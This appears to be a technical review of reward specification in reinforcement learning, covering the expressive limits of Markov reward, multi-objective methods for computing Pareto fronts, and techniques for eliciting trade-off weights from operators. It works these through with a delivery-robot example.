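In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways of stating what one wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, where either ranking may be partial. They prove that, for each of the three, there are goals that no Markov reward expresses. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the highest expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses a ranking of policies if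 their expected returns from the starting state follow that ranking, and a ranking of trajectories if their returns do. Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, deterministic policies, deterministic rewards and a discount factor that is part of the environment, and they ignore whether a reward makes learning easy.

The simplest interesting example has two states and two actions. The designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states and rejects any that takes the same action in both. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions equally good in each state, so the two rejected policies become optimal too. The same thing happens in a grid world if the designer accepts any policy that always moves in one direction, whichever direction that is.

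Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, and even when a wish can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. Under nearly all conditions tested in small random environments, some sets of acceptable policies could not be expressed by any reward, and the share of such sets grew as the policies in them became less alike.

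Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic policy that does not change over time, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A designer could get such a reward by rewarding the agent, in each state, for taking the action the policy would take. But a designer who can write down this reward already has the policy and does not need to train it. The reward may also rank the other policies badly, which matters because training on hard problems rarely finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward to rank all policies correctly.

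Their first theorem covers any rule that ranks all policies by their expected discounted returns on several reward functions. If a single Markov reward for the same environment produces the same ranking, so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. Weighted sums can't reproduce strict priority, the worst-case rule or the strict cap, so no single Markov reward can either, except in degenerate cases such as a cap that every policy meets or one objective that always has the lowest return.

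The second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Most people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal chances, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe such caution with a utility function that flattens out as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward cannot reproduce this. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the return from one is a positive multiple of the return from the other plus a constant, so one return cannot flatten out as the other grows. The proof considers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a given environment rules out. In an environment that branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, a suitable reward can exist, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail to write it.

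Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum expected return for each reward and accepts a policy if it meets every minimum. In the two-state example, one reward gives 1 for each use of the second action and the other gives −1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and minimums of 2 and −8, the discounted uses of the second action must total between 2 and 8. The two rejected policies fail because one never uses the action, for a total of 0, and the other always uses it, for a total of 10. The totals for the two acceptable policies fall within the range.

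For the general result, Miura describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Given finite lists of acceptable and unacceptable policies, suitable rewards and minimums exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies. One reward with one minimum is enough exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones. If all the policies are deterministic, suitable rewards exist unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical frequencies. Unlike Abel and colleagues, Miura does not require the acceptable policies to be optimal. The minimums apply to averages, so a limit of three near misses would allow a robot that alternates between B and D.

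### Adding the return so far to the state

The theorems assume a fixed set of states, so one way around them is to change the states. A robot with a daily cap on near misses should drive differently in the afternoon if it has already had three than if it has had none. If its state includes only its position and surroundings, it cannot tell these situations apart. The usual remedy is to augment the state with the return accumulated so far in the episode.

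*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) illustrates the benefit of knowing the accumulated rewards with a two-step task. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chances, and in the second the agent chooses between the same two rewards. The utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that knows its first reward picks the other one and always gets a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state picks the same reward again half the time, which gives a utility of 0, so it averages 2. Knowing the accumulated rewards is unnecessary if each state always comes with the same accumulated return, as it does in a fully deterministic environment.

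With an augmented state, a designer can turn a curved utility function into an ordinary reward. Kim and colleagues set the reward at each step to the amount by which the step changes the utility of the running total:

reward = u(total including this step) − u(total before this step)

Without discounting, and with a utility of 0 at the start, these differences add up to the utility of the whole run. For the robot's cap, the rule gives 1 for each delivery, nothing for the first three near misses and −10 for each one after that. Over a day of policy B, this adds up to 46 − 20 = 26, which is the day's utility. A standard algorithm can train on this single number, and C scores highest of the five policies. The robot needs to remember only its number of near misses, because the utility is linear in deliveries. A robot that sees this count might beat C by hurrying until the third near miss and taking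 great care afterwards.

*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) counts "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities" among the things a scalar reward can represent, in a passage quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough*. If the reward must be Markov in the original states, the second theorem of Skalse and Abate contradicts this claim. If the reward may depend on the return so far, the claim is correct whenever the aim is to maximise average utility. But the designer has to know the utility function before writing the reward, so a scalar reward can represent what people want without helping anyone find out what that is.

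The construction does not work for a curved utility of the average. The value of one more delivery to a client then depends on how well the policy serves that client across all runs, which cannot be determined from a single run. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do. Röpke cites it for the result that, with a suitable choice of rewards and utility function, the utility of the average can in theory reproduce any ranking of policies that average utility produces. If the rewards count only deliveries and near misses, a robot that alternates between B and D has the same averages as one that makes 38 deliveries with 3 near misses every day.

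Kim and colleagues handle both criteria in one method, which learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. It applies one function to each run, averages the results and applies a second function to the averages. The second function must be concave, meaning that extra gains never count for more than earlier ones, but the first can have almost any smooth shape. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged walker maximised a ratio of distance to effort, weighted mostly towards saving effort. It adopted a crouched gait and fell in 21.3% of episodes. The method had optimised the ratio as intended, but the ratio did not account for staying upright. Adding a second utility term for this reduced falls to 1.7% of episodes.

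Augmenting the state gives the agent more situations to learn about, and their number grows with the number of objectives. If the agent learns from recorded data, the data must cover different accumulated returns as well as different states and actions. Where coverage is thin, the method by Kim and colleagues stays close to the data and achieves a lower utility.

Vamplew and Foale point out a drawback that earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent no longer needs its reward once it stops learning, but an agent with an augmented state must keep measuring its return for as long as it operates. This is easy in a video game, but a robot trained with motion-capture cameras or a simulator's internal data may not have those measurements on the street, and a broken sensor would leave it unable to follow its policy. The delivery robot needs an onboard system that reliably counts near misses every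 day.

The agent can instead estimate its rewards with a learned model, but then it should train with the model from the start. In the two-step task, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which doesn't help the agent choose the second. If an agent trained with the true rewards and then had to rely on the model, its average utility would fall from 4 to 2. Vamplew and Foale add a safer route that always yields (3, 3). An agent that trains with the model learns to take this route and gets a utility of 3 every time.

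## Computing the achievable trade-offs before asking

Even an operator who accepts a weighted sum may struggle to specify k. A team can make the question easier by first training a set of policies and working out which values of k lead to each one.

### Why it helps to look first

As k rises, each policy's utility falls in a straight line: 50 − 10k for A, 46 − 5k for B and 30 − k for D. The best achievable utility at each k is the highest of these lines, so its graph is made of straight segments, each with a single best policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this shape for weighted sums in general. For the robot, the segments meet at the thresholds k = 0.8 and k = 4. An operator who has narrowed k to between 1 and 3.5 can stop there, because B is best throughout that range. If the range is 3.5 to 4.5, the operator still has to decide whether k is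 below 4, where B is best, or above it, where D is best.

Another common argument, plausible but thinly supported, is that people judge real options better than abstract importance. An operator can picture B and D as two kinds of working day, but "safety matters twice as much as deliveries" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how much safety and how many deliveries. Zintgraf and colleagues took the idea as a premise. The user study by Booth and colleagues suggests that people are poor at setting reward numbers, but it had no group that chose among finished policies instead. Papers on computing the front add little evidence because they usually simulate users. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025), for example, evaluated sets of policies with randomly generated utility functions. The argument from thresholds is safer because it doesn't depend on how well people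 do either task.

### Training again at chosen weights

The obvious method is to train one policy for each of several evenly spaced weights. If near misses get weight w and deliveries get 1 − w, then k = w/(1 − w). Eleven runs, with w = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, would produce A five times, and the other six would produce only B and D.

Optimistic linear support, which *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes, avoids most of this repetition by using the policies found so far to choose the next weight. On the robot it would go like this:

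1. Train for deliveries alone, which gives A, and for near misses alone, which gives D.
2. Find the corner weight, the k at which the best known policy changes. A and D tie at k = 2.2, with a utility of 27.8 each.
3. Train at k = 2.2. This gives B, with a utility of 34.9.
4. B creates two new corners, at k = 0.8 with A and at k = 4 with D. Train at the one that leaves more room for improvement, then at the other.
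5. Neither run finds anything better, so stop.

Five runs establish that A, B and D include a best policy for every k.

The choice in step 4 rests on an optimistic estimate of the possible improvement. No policy scores above 34.9 at k = 2.2, and every policy has at least one near miss. Raising k from 2.2 to 4 therefore lowers any policy's score by at least 1.8, so no policy can score above 33.1 at k = 4. B and D score 26 there, so the improvement is at most 7.1 deliveries. Similar reasoning gives at most 2.6 at k = 0.8, so k = 4 goes first.

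Checking the corners is enough, because the gap between the best known utility and the true best is largest at a corner. Between two corners, the best known utility is a straight line, while the true best is either straight or curves below the line joining its ends.

The optimistic estimate assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weight. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that deep learning does not guarantee this. In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) instead rank the corners by an improvement the agent can already achieve with its stored policies. For each policy, they store an estimate of the return on every objective after each action. At a new k, the agent can compare these estimates across all stored policies in every state and take the action with the highest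 estimated utility. This combined policy is provably at least as good as each stored one. The next training run goes to the corner where the combined policy improves most on the stored ones. The set improves steadily, and if the training runs fall short of the optimum by a bounded amount, so does the final set.

Later runs can reuse earlier training, as in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), where each run begins with the network trained at the nearest objective weights.

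If the front is a smooth curve rather than a few points, evenly spaced weights tend to bunch policies together on some parts of it and leave other parts empty. SURF, a method by Jiang and colleagues, spaces the policies more evenly. It trains briefly at evenly spaced weights, then adds up the distances between neighbouring return vectors to estimate how far along the front each weight's policy lies. It uses these estimates to pick new weights that should give equally spaced policies, continues training from the existing policies, and repeats. In Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark where a submarine trades treasure against travel time, the largest gap between neighbours was 17 times the smallest with even weights and 1.45 times with SURF. For a small language model that had to write good and factually faithful summaries, SURF reduced the ratio from 5.9 to 2.9, but with a standard deviation of 5.4,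 since each estimate used only 64 prompts. Even spacing also depends on the units used for each objective, so counting deliveries by the dozen would move the points.

### One network for every weight

A single network can take the weights as an extra input, so that one training process covers all of them. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train a network that receives the state s and the weights ω and estimates, for each action, the future return on every objective. Its training target is

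y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, ω\*)

where r is the list of rewards just received, s′ is the next state, and a\* and ω\* are the action and weights whose estimated returns score highest under ω. The search over ω\* is the distinctive part. If the network has already found a good route while practising with k = 3, it can use that route at k = 2 without rediscovering it. Fitting the whole list of returns is difficult on its own, because the front contains many separate solutions and the training error changes abruptly between them. Training therefore starts with that fit and gradually shifts to fitting only the weighted sum.

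With weighted sums, such a network has to learn jumps, such as the switch from B to D at k = 4. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this with a smooth version of the worst-shortfall utility:

u = −τ log Σ exp(ωⱼ(Iⱼ − fⱼ)/τ)

Here fⱼ is the average return on objective j, Iⱼ is at least as high as the return any policy can reach on that objective, and τ sets the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, u approaches minus the largest weighted shortfall. They prove that each set of positive weights then leads to exactly one return vector on the front, and this vector moves gradually as the weights change.

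Their algorithm finds it by calculating how much a small increase in each objective would raise u, then using those amounts as the weights of an ordinary reward. It improves the policy on that reward, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy, and then recalculates the weights. An objective that lags gets more weight in the next round. The proofs cover small environments and policies that may randomise, so on the robot the method would produce mixtures of B and D and never C. The deep-learning version has no guarantees, but it had the best average rank among recent methods on eight benchmark tasks.

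### Finding C without randomising

An operator with a daily cap needs C, which no weighted sum selects. The algorithm by Röpke and colleagues, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), can find it because it replaces weights with minimum standards:

1. Train for each objective alone. The best values found, 50 deliveries and 1 near miss, form the top corner of a box. The worst values on the front, 30 deliveries and 10 near misses, form the bottom corner. With more objectives the worst values are harder to find, so IPRO minimises each objective separately to get a safe lower limit.
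2. Take a bottom corner of the unexplored region as a list of minimums, and train a policy that beats all of them and that no other policy beats on every objective.
3. If there is one, add it to the set. Discard the region it dominates, and the region that would beat it on every objective, since that must be empty. New corners appear where the discarded regions meet the rest.
4. If there is none, discard everything that beats the minimums.
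5. Repeat, starting with the corner that promises the largest gain, until no missing policy could exceed a known one by more than a chosen tolerance.

For the robot, with A and D already in hand, the search runs as follows:

| Deliveries must exceed | Near misses must stay below | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | B |
| 30 | 5 | C |
| 36 | 5 | none |
| 46 | 10 | none |
| 30 | 3 | none |

Seven training runs are enough to find the whole front and confirm that it is complete. A team that stops early still knows how large its error could be. Once B is in the set, a policy not yet found can make at most four more deliveries than B and have at most four fewer near misses.

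The training in step 2 needs a single score. Röpke and colleagues use

score = min λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ) + ρ Σ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ)

where v is the policy's return vector, r is the list of minimums, and each λⱼ is one divided by the range of objective j. The minimum picks out the policy's weakest margin. The sum, with a small factor ρ, breaks ties in favour of policies that do better elsewhere. In the table's first row, B's margins are 0.80 and 0.56, and no other policy has a weakest margin as high. The sum can pull the result slightly below one of the minimums, so the tolerance has to be large enough to absorb this. Alternatively, training can maximise the plain sum of returns subject to the minimums.

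A training run may fail to find a policy that exists. If a later run finds a policy in a region that IPRO had excluded from its search, the algorithm returns to the mistaken step, corrects it and replays the later steps, reusing their results where it can.

Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with other methods on three benchmarks, measuring how far each method's set of policies fell short of the best policies that any method had found. On Deep Sea Treasure, whose front has points like C, IPRO found all of these best policies with two of its three training algorithms. The method by Alegre and colleagues fell short by 5.2 on average and the 2019 network by 28.6. On a mining task designed with a front that suits weighted sums, both weighted-sum methods did better than IPRO, falling short by 0.42 compared with at least 0.54. IPRO also tended to need more experience, because it learns one policy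 at a time.

### Starting from agents that already exist

A company may already own a fast robot and a careful one, each trained on one objective. In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) build policies that trade off such objectives, using the existing robots' policies, recorded experience, and critics, which are networks that estimate how good an action is for an objective.

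MAPEX looks for a wide gap between neighbouring policies on the current front and derives weights from the gap's midpoint. It mixes the specialists' recordings in proportion to those weights. For each recorded action, the critics estimate how much better it is than the new policy's choice, and MAPEX combines their estimates using the same weights. The new policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with exponentially more emphasis on the better ones, up to a limit. MAPEX adds this policy to the set and repeats the process for another gap.

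On a simulated hopping robot, MAPEX matched a rival method's front with about 100 new samples, while the rival needed about 100,000. That is 0.1% as many, which doesn't match the 0.001% given in the abstract. The saving applies only if the specialists already exist. When Thakar and colleagues counted the specialists' training and gave every method the same total, MAPEX had a lower hypervolume, a measure of how much a set of policies dominates, than the best rival on all five tasks. On one task, its hypervolume was less than half the best rival's. MAPEX also cannot produce behaviour that the recordings lack. If the fast robot stays on the road and the careful one on the pavement, blending them may give a policy that is bad at both. The tests covered only two objectives.

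### Reading the front

Once the policies exist, the useful figures are the prices of moving between them:

| Move | Near misses avoided | Deliveries lost | Deliveries lost per near miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B to D | 4 | 16 | 4 |

These exchange rates are the two thresholds for k. An interviewer can ask the operator for two choices instead of a number: whether avoiding five near misses is worth losing four deliveries, and whether avoiding four more is worth losing another sixteen. An operator who refuses both trades prefers A, one who accepts both prefers D, and one who accepts only the first prefers B. These questions are enough if the operator's preferences fit a weighted sum. An operator with a cap should also see C, even though no value of k makes it the best option.

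B is a knee point, a policy on the front where a small gain in either objective requires a large loss in the other. The amount of the other objective given up to avoid a near miss rises fivefold there. Knee points make good provisional choices because they stay best over a wide range of weights, here from 0.8 to 4. But the location of a knee depends on what the robot can do, not on what the operator prefers, and an operator with k = 5 would still prefer D.

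Researchers often summarise a front by its hypervolume. They choose a reference point with poor outcomes and measure the region between it and the policies. With 30 deliveries and 10 near misses as the reference point, B covers a rectangle of 16 deliveries by 5 near misses, an area of 80. C adds 12. A and D add nothing, because each is level with the reference point on one objective. The front's hypervolume is therefore 92.

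A set containing only B and C has the same hypervolume as the full front, 92, but an operator with k = 5 gets a utility of 21 from it and would have got 25 from D. If the reference point moves to 0 deliveries and 20 near misses, the full front's hypervolume becomes 862. Leaving out D then lowers it by 60 and leaving out B lowers it by 50, but neither figure measures what the operator wants.

Real comparisons show the same weakness. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) warns that a varied set of mediocre policies can have a high hypervolume. On a task that trades fishing against gathering wood, Jiang and colleagues found nearly identical hypervolumes for five methods, although the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. A more relevant measure is the maximum utility loss, the most that any user in a given group would lose by choosing from this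 set instead of the full front, though its usefulness depends on how well we guess who the users are. For operators with k between 0 and 5, the maximum loss from keeping only B and C is four deliveries.

### What it costs and how it misleads

The number of policies can grow quickly with the number of objectives. Röpke and colleagues prove a formula for the worst case. If each objective's range is ten times the tolerance, IPRO needs up to 19 rounds for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. A team that has established that a weighted sum is suitable need not compute the full front, since the set it needs is often much smaller, as Hayes and colleagues note.

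The data can grow far more slowly than the list of policies. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, asks how many simulator queries are enough to produce a nearly optimal policy for any weighted sum, with the weights announced only afterwards. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the worst case is

S × A × H³/ε² × min(S, 1 + ln m)

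for S states, A actions, m objectives and an allowed error of ε, where H = 1/(1 − γ). Going from two objectives to ten raises 1 + ln m from 1.7 to 3.3, so the data roughly doubles, whereas earlier bounds of this kind grew fivefold. The number of states caps the growth. The saving comes from using the same data for every set of weights. The result covers small environments with a simulator that can start from any state, and it counts queries, not computing time. It also does not extend to listing the whole front.

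Every point on a computed front is an estimate. Suppose the robot's results varied from day to day, and a short trial put B at six near misses instead of five. The thresholds would move from 0.8 and 4 to 1 and 3.2. An operator with k = 3.5 would then get D instead of B and lose two deliveries' worth of utility. Keeping only the policies that look undominated makes the estimation error worse, because it favours policies that were lucky in their trials. The team should test the remaining policies again on fresh runs before showing them to anyone.

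Poor training does more damage because its effects can be mistaken for a real limit on what the robot can achieve. If training for D stops too early and yields 24 deliveries instead of 30, each near miss avoided beyond B appears to require giving up 5.5 deliveries instead of 4. An operator with k = 5 would conclude that the extra safety isn't worth it, when the robot only needed more training. The choice of training algorithm alone can have a large effect. On a task where a simulated arm reaches for four targets, IPRO's set fell short by 2.8 with one algorithm and by 15.0 with another.

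A quick check can detect some of these failures, because a policy trained for a particular k should score at least as high at that k as every other policy in the set. At k = 5, the undertrained D scores 19 and B scores 21, so D needs more training. The check doesn't work if every policy in the set is equally undertrained. The table of returns also doesn't show how policies with similar scores differ in behaviour.

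### When to skip it

If the weights are already known, one training run is enough, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The weights are known when, for example, a contract fixes the price of each near miss. A legal limit can also make one run enough. If the robot may have at most three near misses a day and the operator otherwise cares only about deliveries, the team can train for C directly.

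The full computation is also hard to justify when each run is expensive or has to take place among real pedestrians. In that case, the team can first ask the operator for a rough range for k. An operator who is sure that k lies between 1 and 3 needs only B. Training at both ends of that range would confirm this, since a policy that is best at two values of k is best at every value between them. If the operator can't give a range, training A and D first shows how much the outcome depends on k. If they had differed by only one delivery and one near miss, the operator's answer would have made little difference.

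## Asking for weights, targets and limits directly

The computed policies show that only two thresholds matter, k = 0.8 and k = 4, but not where the operator stands relative to them. To find out, an interviewer can ask how much each objective should count, what results the operator hopes for, or what they refuse to accept. Most experiments on these questions are about weights, and they show that the answers depend heavily on how the interviewer asks.

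### Three ways to ask for a weight

Swing weighting ties each weight to a definite improvement. For the robot it takes four steps:

1. Take the ranges from the Pareto front: 30 to 50 deliveries and 10 to 1 near misses.
2. Describe an imaginary policy with the worst result on both, 30 deliveries and 10 near misses, and ask which objective the operator would move to its best value first. Say they choose safety. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points.
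3. Ask how much the other swing, from 30 to 50 deliveries, is worth by comparison. Say the operator answers half as much, which is 50 points.
4. Convert the points into an exchange rate. Nine fewer near misses are worth twice as much as 20 more deliveries, or 40 deliveries, so k = 40/9, about 4.4.

At that rate D has a utility of 25.6 and B has 23.8, so training produces D.

The imaginary policy keeps people from rating importance in general. *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics* (Pape, 2020) gives two reasons why a rating from 0 to 10 misleads. People disagree about what a 5 means, and something can matter greatly even when there is little to gain from improving it. Payroll, for example, is essential to a company, but most Western companies already run it well enough, so improving it deserves little weight.

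The trade-off method looks for two options that the operator finds equally good. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe the standard procedure. The interviewer first asks the operator to compare options that are best on one objective and worst on the rest, which for the robot are A and D. If the operator prefers D, safety carries more weight over these ranges. The interviewer then compares A, which has 50 deliveries and 10 near misses, with an imaginary policy that has 30 deliveries and 10 near misses, and lowers the imaginary policy's near misses until the operator finds the two equally good. If this happens at 5.5, the operator would give up 20 deliveries to avoid 4.5 near misses, which again makes k about 4.4.

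This answer is already an exchange rate, so nobody has to interpret the word "important". But the questions are hard to answer. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) reviews weighting experiments and notes that Beattie and Baron saw their participants struggle with trade-offs.

In ratio methods, a person states how many times more important one objective is than another. The analytic hierarchy process collects these ratios for pairs of objectives, and the best-worst method needs fewer pairs. In the best-worst method, as described in *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei, 2026), the person first picks the most and least important objectives. They then use numbers from 1 to 9 to compare the most important objective with all the others, and all the others with the least important one. For ten objectives, this takes 17 comparisons,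 whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

Suppose the robot's operator also cares about quiet. They call safety 2 times as important as deliveries and 5 times as important as quiet, and deliveries 2 times as important as quiet. These answers conflict, because the first and third imply that safety is 4 times as important as quiet, not 5. The method picks the weights that minimize the largest error in any ratio, here 60.1% for safety, 27.4% for deliveries and 12.5% for quiet. That largest error, 0.19, measures how far the answers contradict one another. Swing weighting and the trade-off method don't reveal such conflicts unless the interviewer adds extra questions.

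The best-worst method also has the weakness of asking people about "importance". Brunelli and colleagues point out that this means importance in general, whereas a weight in an additive utility function is a rate of substitution. A variant called the best-worst trade-off keeps the pattern of comparisons but has people match options, as in the trade-off method.

### What "twice as important" leaves out

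An operator who calls safety twice as important as deliveries can end up with different policies, depending on the amounts the words refer to:

| What "twice" compares | k | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 near misses with 30 to 50 deliveries | 4.4 | D |
| One near miss with one delivery | 2 | B |
| 30 to 1 near misses with 30 to 50 deliveries | 1.4 | B |

An engineer who uses the 2 directly in the reward, as a penalty of two deliveries per near miss, gets B, whereas swing weighting gave D. The last row shows the effect of a cautious team setting the worst case at 30 near misses. For an operator with k = 4.4, avoiding 29 near misses is worth 129 deliveries, so they should now say the safety swing is 6.4 times as valuable as the delivery swing. If they still say "twice", the wider range reduces the calculated k by more than two thirds.

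People tend to stay close to their first answer. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little with both methods tested. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 if the weights adjust fully and 0 if they do not adjust. According to Monat's review, their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. An operator who makes a third of the required adjustment to the wider range, from 2 to about 3.5, ends up with k = 2.4 and still gets B.

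The elicitation method makes a large difference to range sensitivity. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. Monat gives the range sensitivity index as 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for the trade-off method. These results are good evidence for preferring swing weighting or the trade-off method to direct ratings, although neither reached 1.

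These results have a more charitable reading. Two experiments in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) suggested that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the list of options changes slightly. If so, their weights may be sensible, but for a range the interviewer doesn't know.

Monat's remedy is to ask for that range. People name a value they would call terrible and one they would call excellent, regardless of the options available, and then rate importance in the usual way. Monat tested this on 42 students and staff with three cars whose prices differed by at most $200. Swing weighting and Monat's method put the same car first for nearly everyone. But swing weighting led 14% of participants to rank the cheapest car above one that cost $100 more, did one more mile per gallon and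 scored one point higher for style, while Monat's method led nobody to do so. In a similar test with televisions, the figures were 23% and zero. The methods hardly differed for electric guitars, where few people gave price much weight.

Monat counts the 14% as errors, but a buyer may reasonably prefer saving $100 to getting one more mile per gallon and slightly better style. The endpoints are also unreliable. The car price people called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and nothing ensured that a person's weight for price referred to the range they had named. Von Nitzsch and Weber had found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than others, though Monat replies that they never asked people for endpoints of this kind.

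A reward designer is safer stating the range in every question and taking it from existing policies. Bergup and colleagues did this in their campus study, calculating the best and worst value of each measure over all 691 energy systems, allowing for uncertainty, before they asked anyone for swing weights. The interviewer can also repeat the question with a different range. An operator who says "twice" both times is probably rating importance in general, and the interviewer should switch to matching options.

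### Splitting, anchoring and disagreement between methods

Dividing an objective into parts tends to raise its total weight, as Weber and colleagues reported in 1988. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) explain this by supposing that people start from equal weights and adjust too little towards the weights they want. An operator who values the two swings equally has k = 2.2 and gets B. If the team then lists near misses with adults and with children as separate objectives, and the operator leaves all three weights equal, safety gets two thirds of the total, k doubles to 4.4, and training produces D.

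Jacobi and Hobbs use their model to estimate the distortion and correct for it. The model also suggests a simple precaution of asking for the weight of near misses as a whole first, then dividing it among the different kinds. The starting point is then half for safety and half for deliveries, however many kinds of near miss the team distinguishes.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to whatever number comes first. In the trade-off method, the interviewer starts from the worst value, so people may stop adjusting too early. If the robot's operator stops at 6 near misses when 5.5 would match their preferences, k comes out as 5 instead of 4.4. Sun and colleagues tested for this with 336 participants, who chose between apartments described by three attributes. Each participant went through several versions of the procedure, including one that compared everything with the most important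 attribute and one that compared everything with the least important.

A calculation shows why the two versions disagree. Suppose an operator's true weights for safety, deliveries and quiet are in the ratio 4:2:1, and every adjustment stops a fifth short:

| Weights | Safety | Deliveries | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| All compared with safety | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| All compared with quiet | 59% | 29% | 12% |
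| Best-worst trade-off | 61% | 27% | 12% |

Sun and colleagues found that anchoring had a significant effect and that the best-worst trade-off, which combines both sets of comparisons, reduced it. But studies of this kind usually look for inconsistency between answers, because there is no correct answer to how much someone should care about rent. In the calculation, combining the comparisons removes the inconsistency but still gives safety too much weight, because every adjustment started from the same end. With only two objectives, combining them doesn't help, since both sets contain the same question.

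Starting from the opposite end is more promising for the robot. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) reports an earlier experiment by the same research group, in which 320 participants placed values along the scale of a single objective. The starting point shifted their answers, and either adding an opposite anchor or removing the anchor reduced the shift. An interviewer could therefore ask the robot's matching question twice, first lowering near misses from 10 and then raising them from 1. If the operator stops at 6 and then at 5, the midpoint is 5.5.

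Swing weighting seems to err in the other direction. In an experiment by Rezaei, cited by Sun and colleagues, the true weights were known, and swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) studies the same pull towards equal weights. That experiment's result fits Fischer's finding that trade-off judgements gave the top attribute more weight than swing weighting did. For an operator who puts safety first, swing weighting would tend to understate k and the trade-off method to overstate it. If both give a k above 4, D is a fairly safe choice. If swing weighting gives 3 and the trade-off method gives 5, the choice between B and D remains open.

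Borcherding and colleagues (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, did this kind of cross-check systematically. They had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States by the ratio, swing and trade-off methods, and by pricing out, which expresses each improvement in money. They checked whether each person's ranking of the attributes agreed with the numbers that person gave, and whether the methods agreed with one another. A team with one operator can make both checks in a single interview.

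### Accepting a range as an answer

An interviewer can also let people give bounds. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) adapts swing weighting to allow this, and applies it to an invasive crayfish found in Sweden in 2012. An expert with over 30 years of experience had to weigh environmental harm, how long it would last, feasibility and cost, without knowing whether any crayfish were left. Even with wide bounds on both the values and the probabilities, the analysis ruled out draining the water in combination with dredging, a biocide or a higher pH.

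For the robot, the policy switches from B to D at k = 4, where the safety swing is worth 1.8 times the delivery swing. An operator who puts this ratio between 1.2 and 1.6 therefore gets B, but a range of 1.5 to 2.5 leaves both policies possible. The earlier answer of "twice" was fragile because lowering it by slightly more than a tenth would have changed the policy from D to B.

### Stating targets

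Some people find it easier to say what results they want. Reference-point methods, which the Polish researcher Andrzej Wierzbicki developed, take a target for each objective and look for the policy that comes closest to meeting all of them. Suppose the operator hopes for 40 deliveries and 3 near misses. Dividing each shortfall by the range of the objective, 20 deliveries or 9 near misses, puts them on a common scale:

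| Policy | Shortfall in deliveries | Shortfall in safety | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| B | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | **0.20** |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

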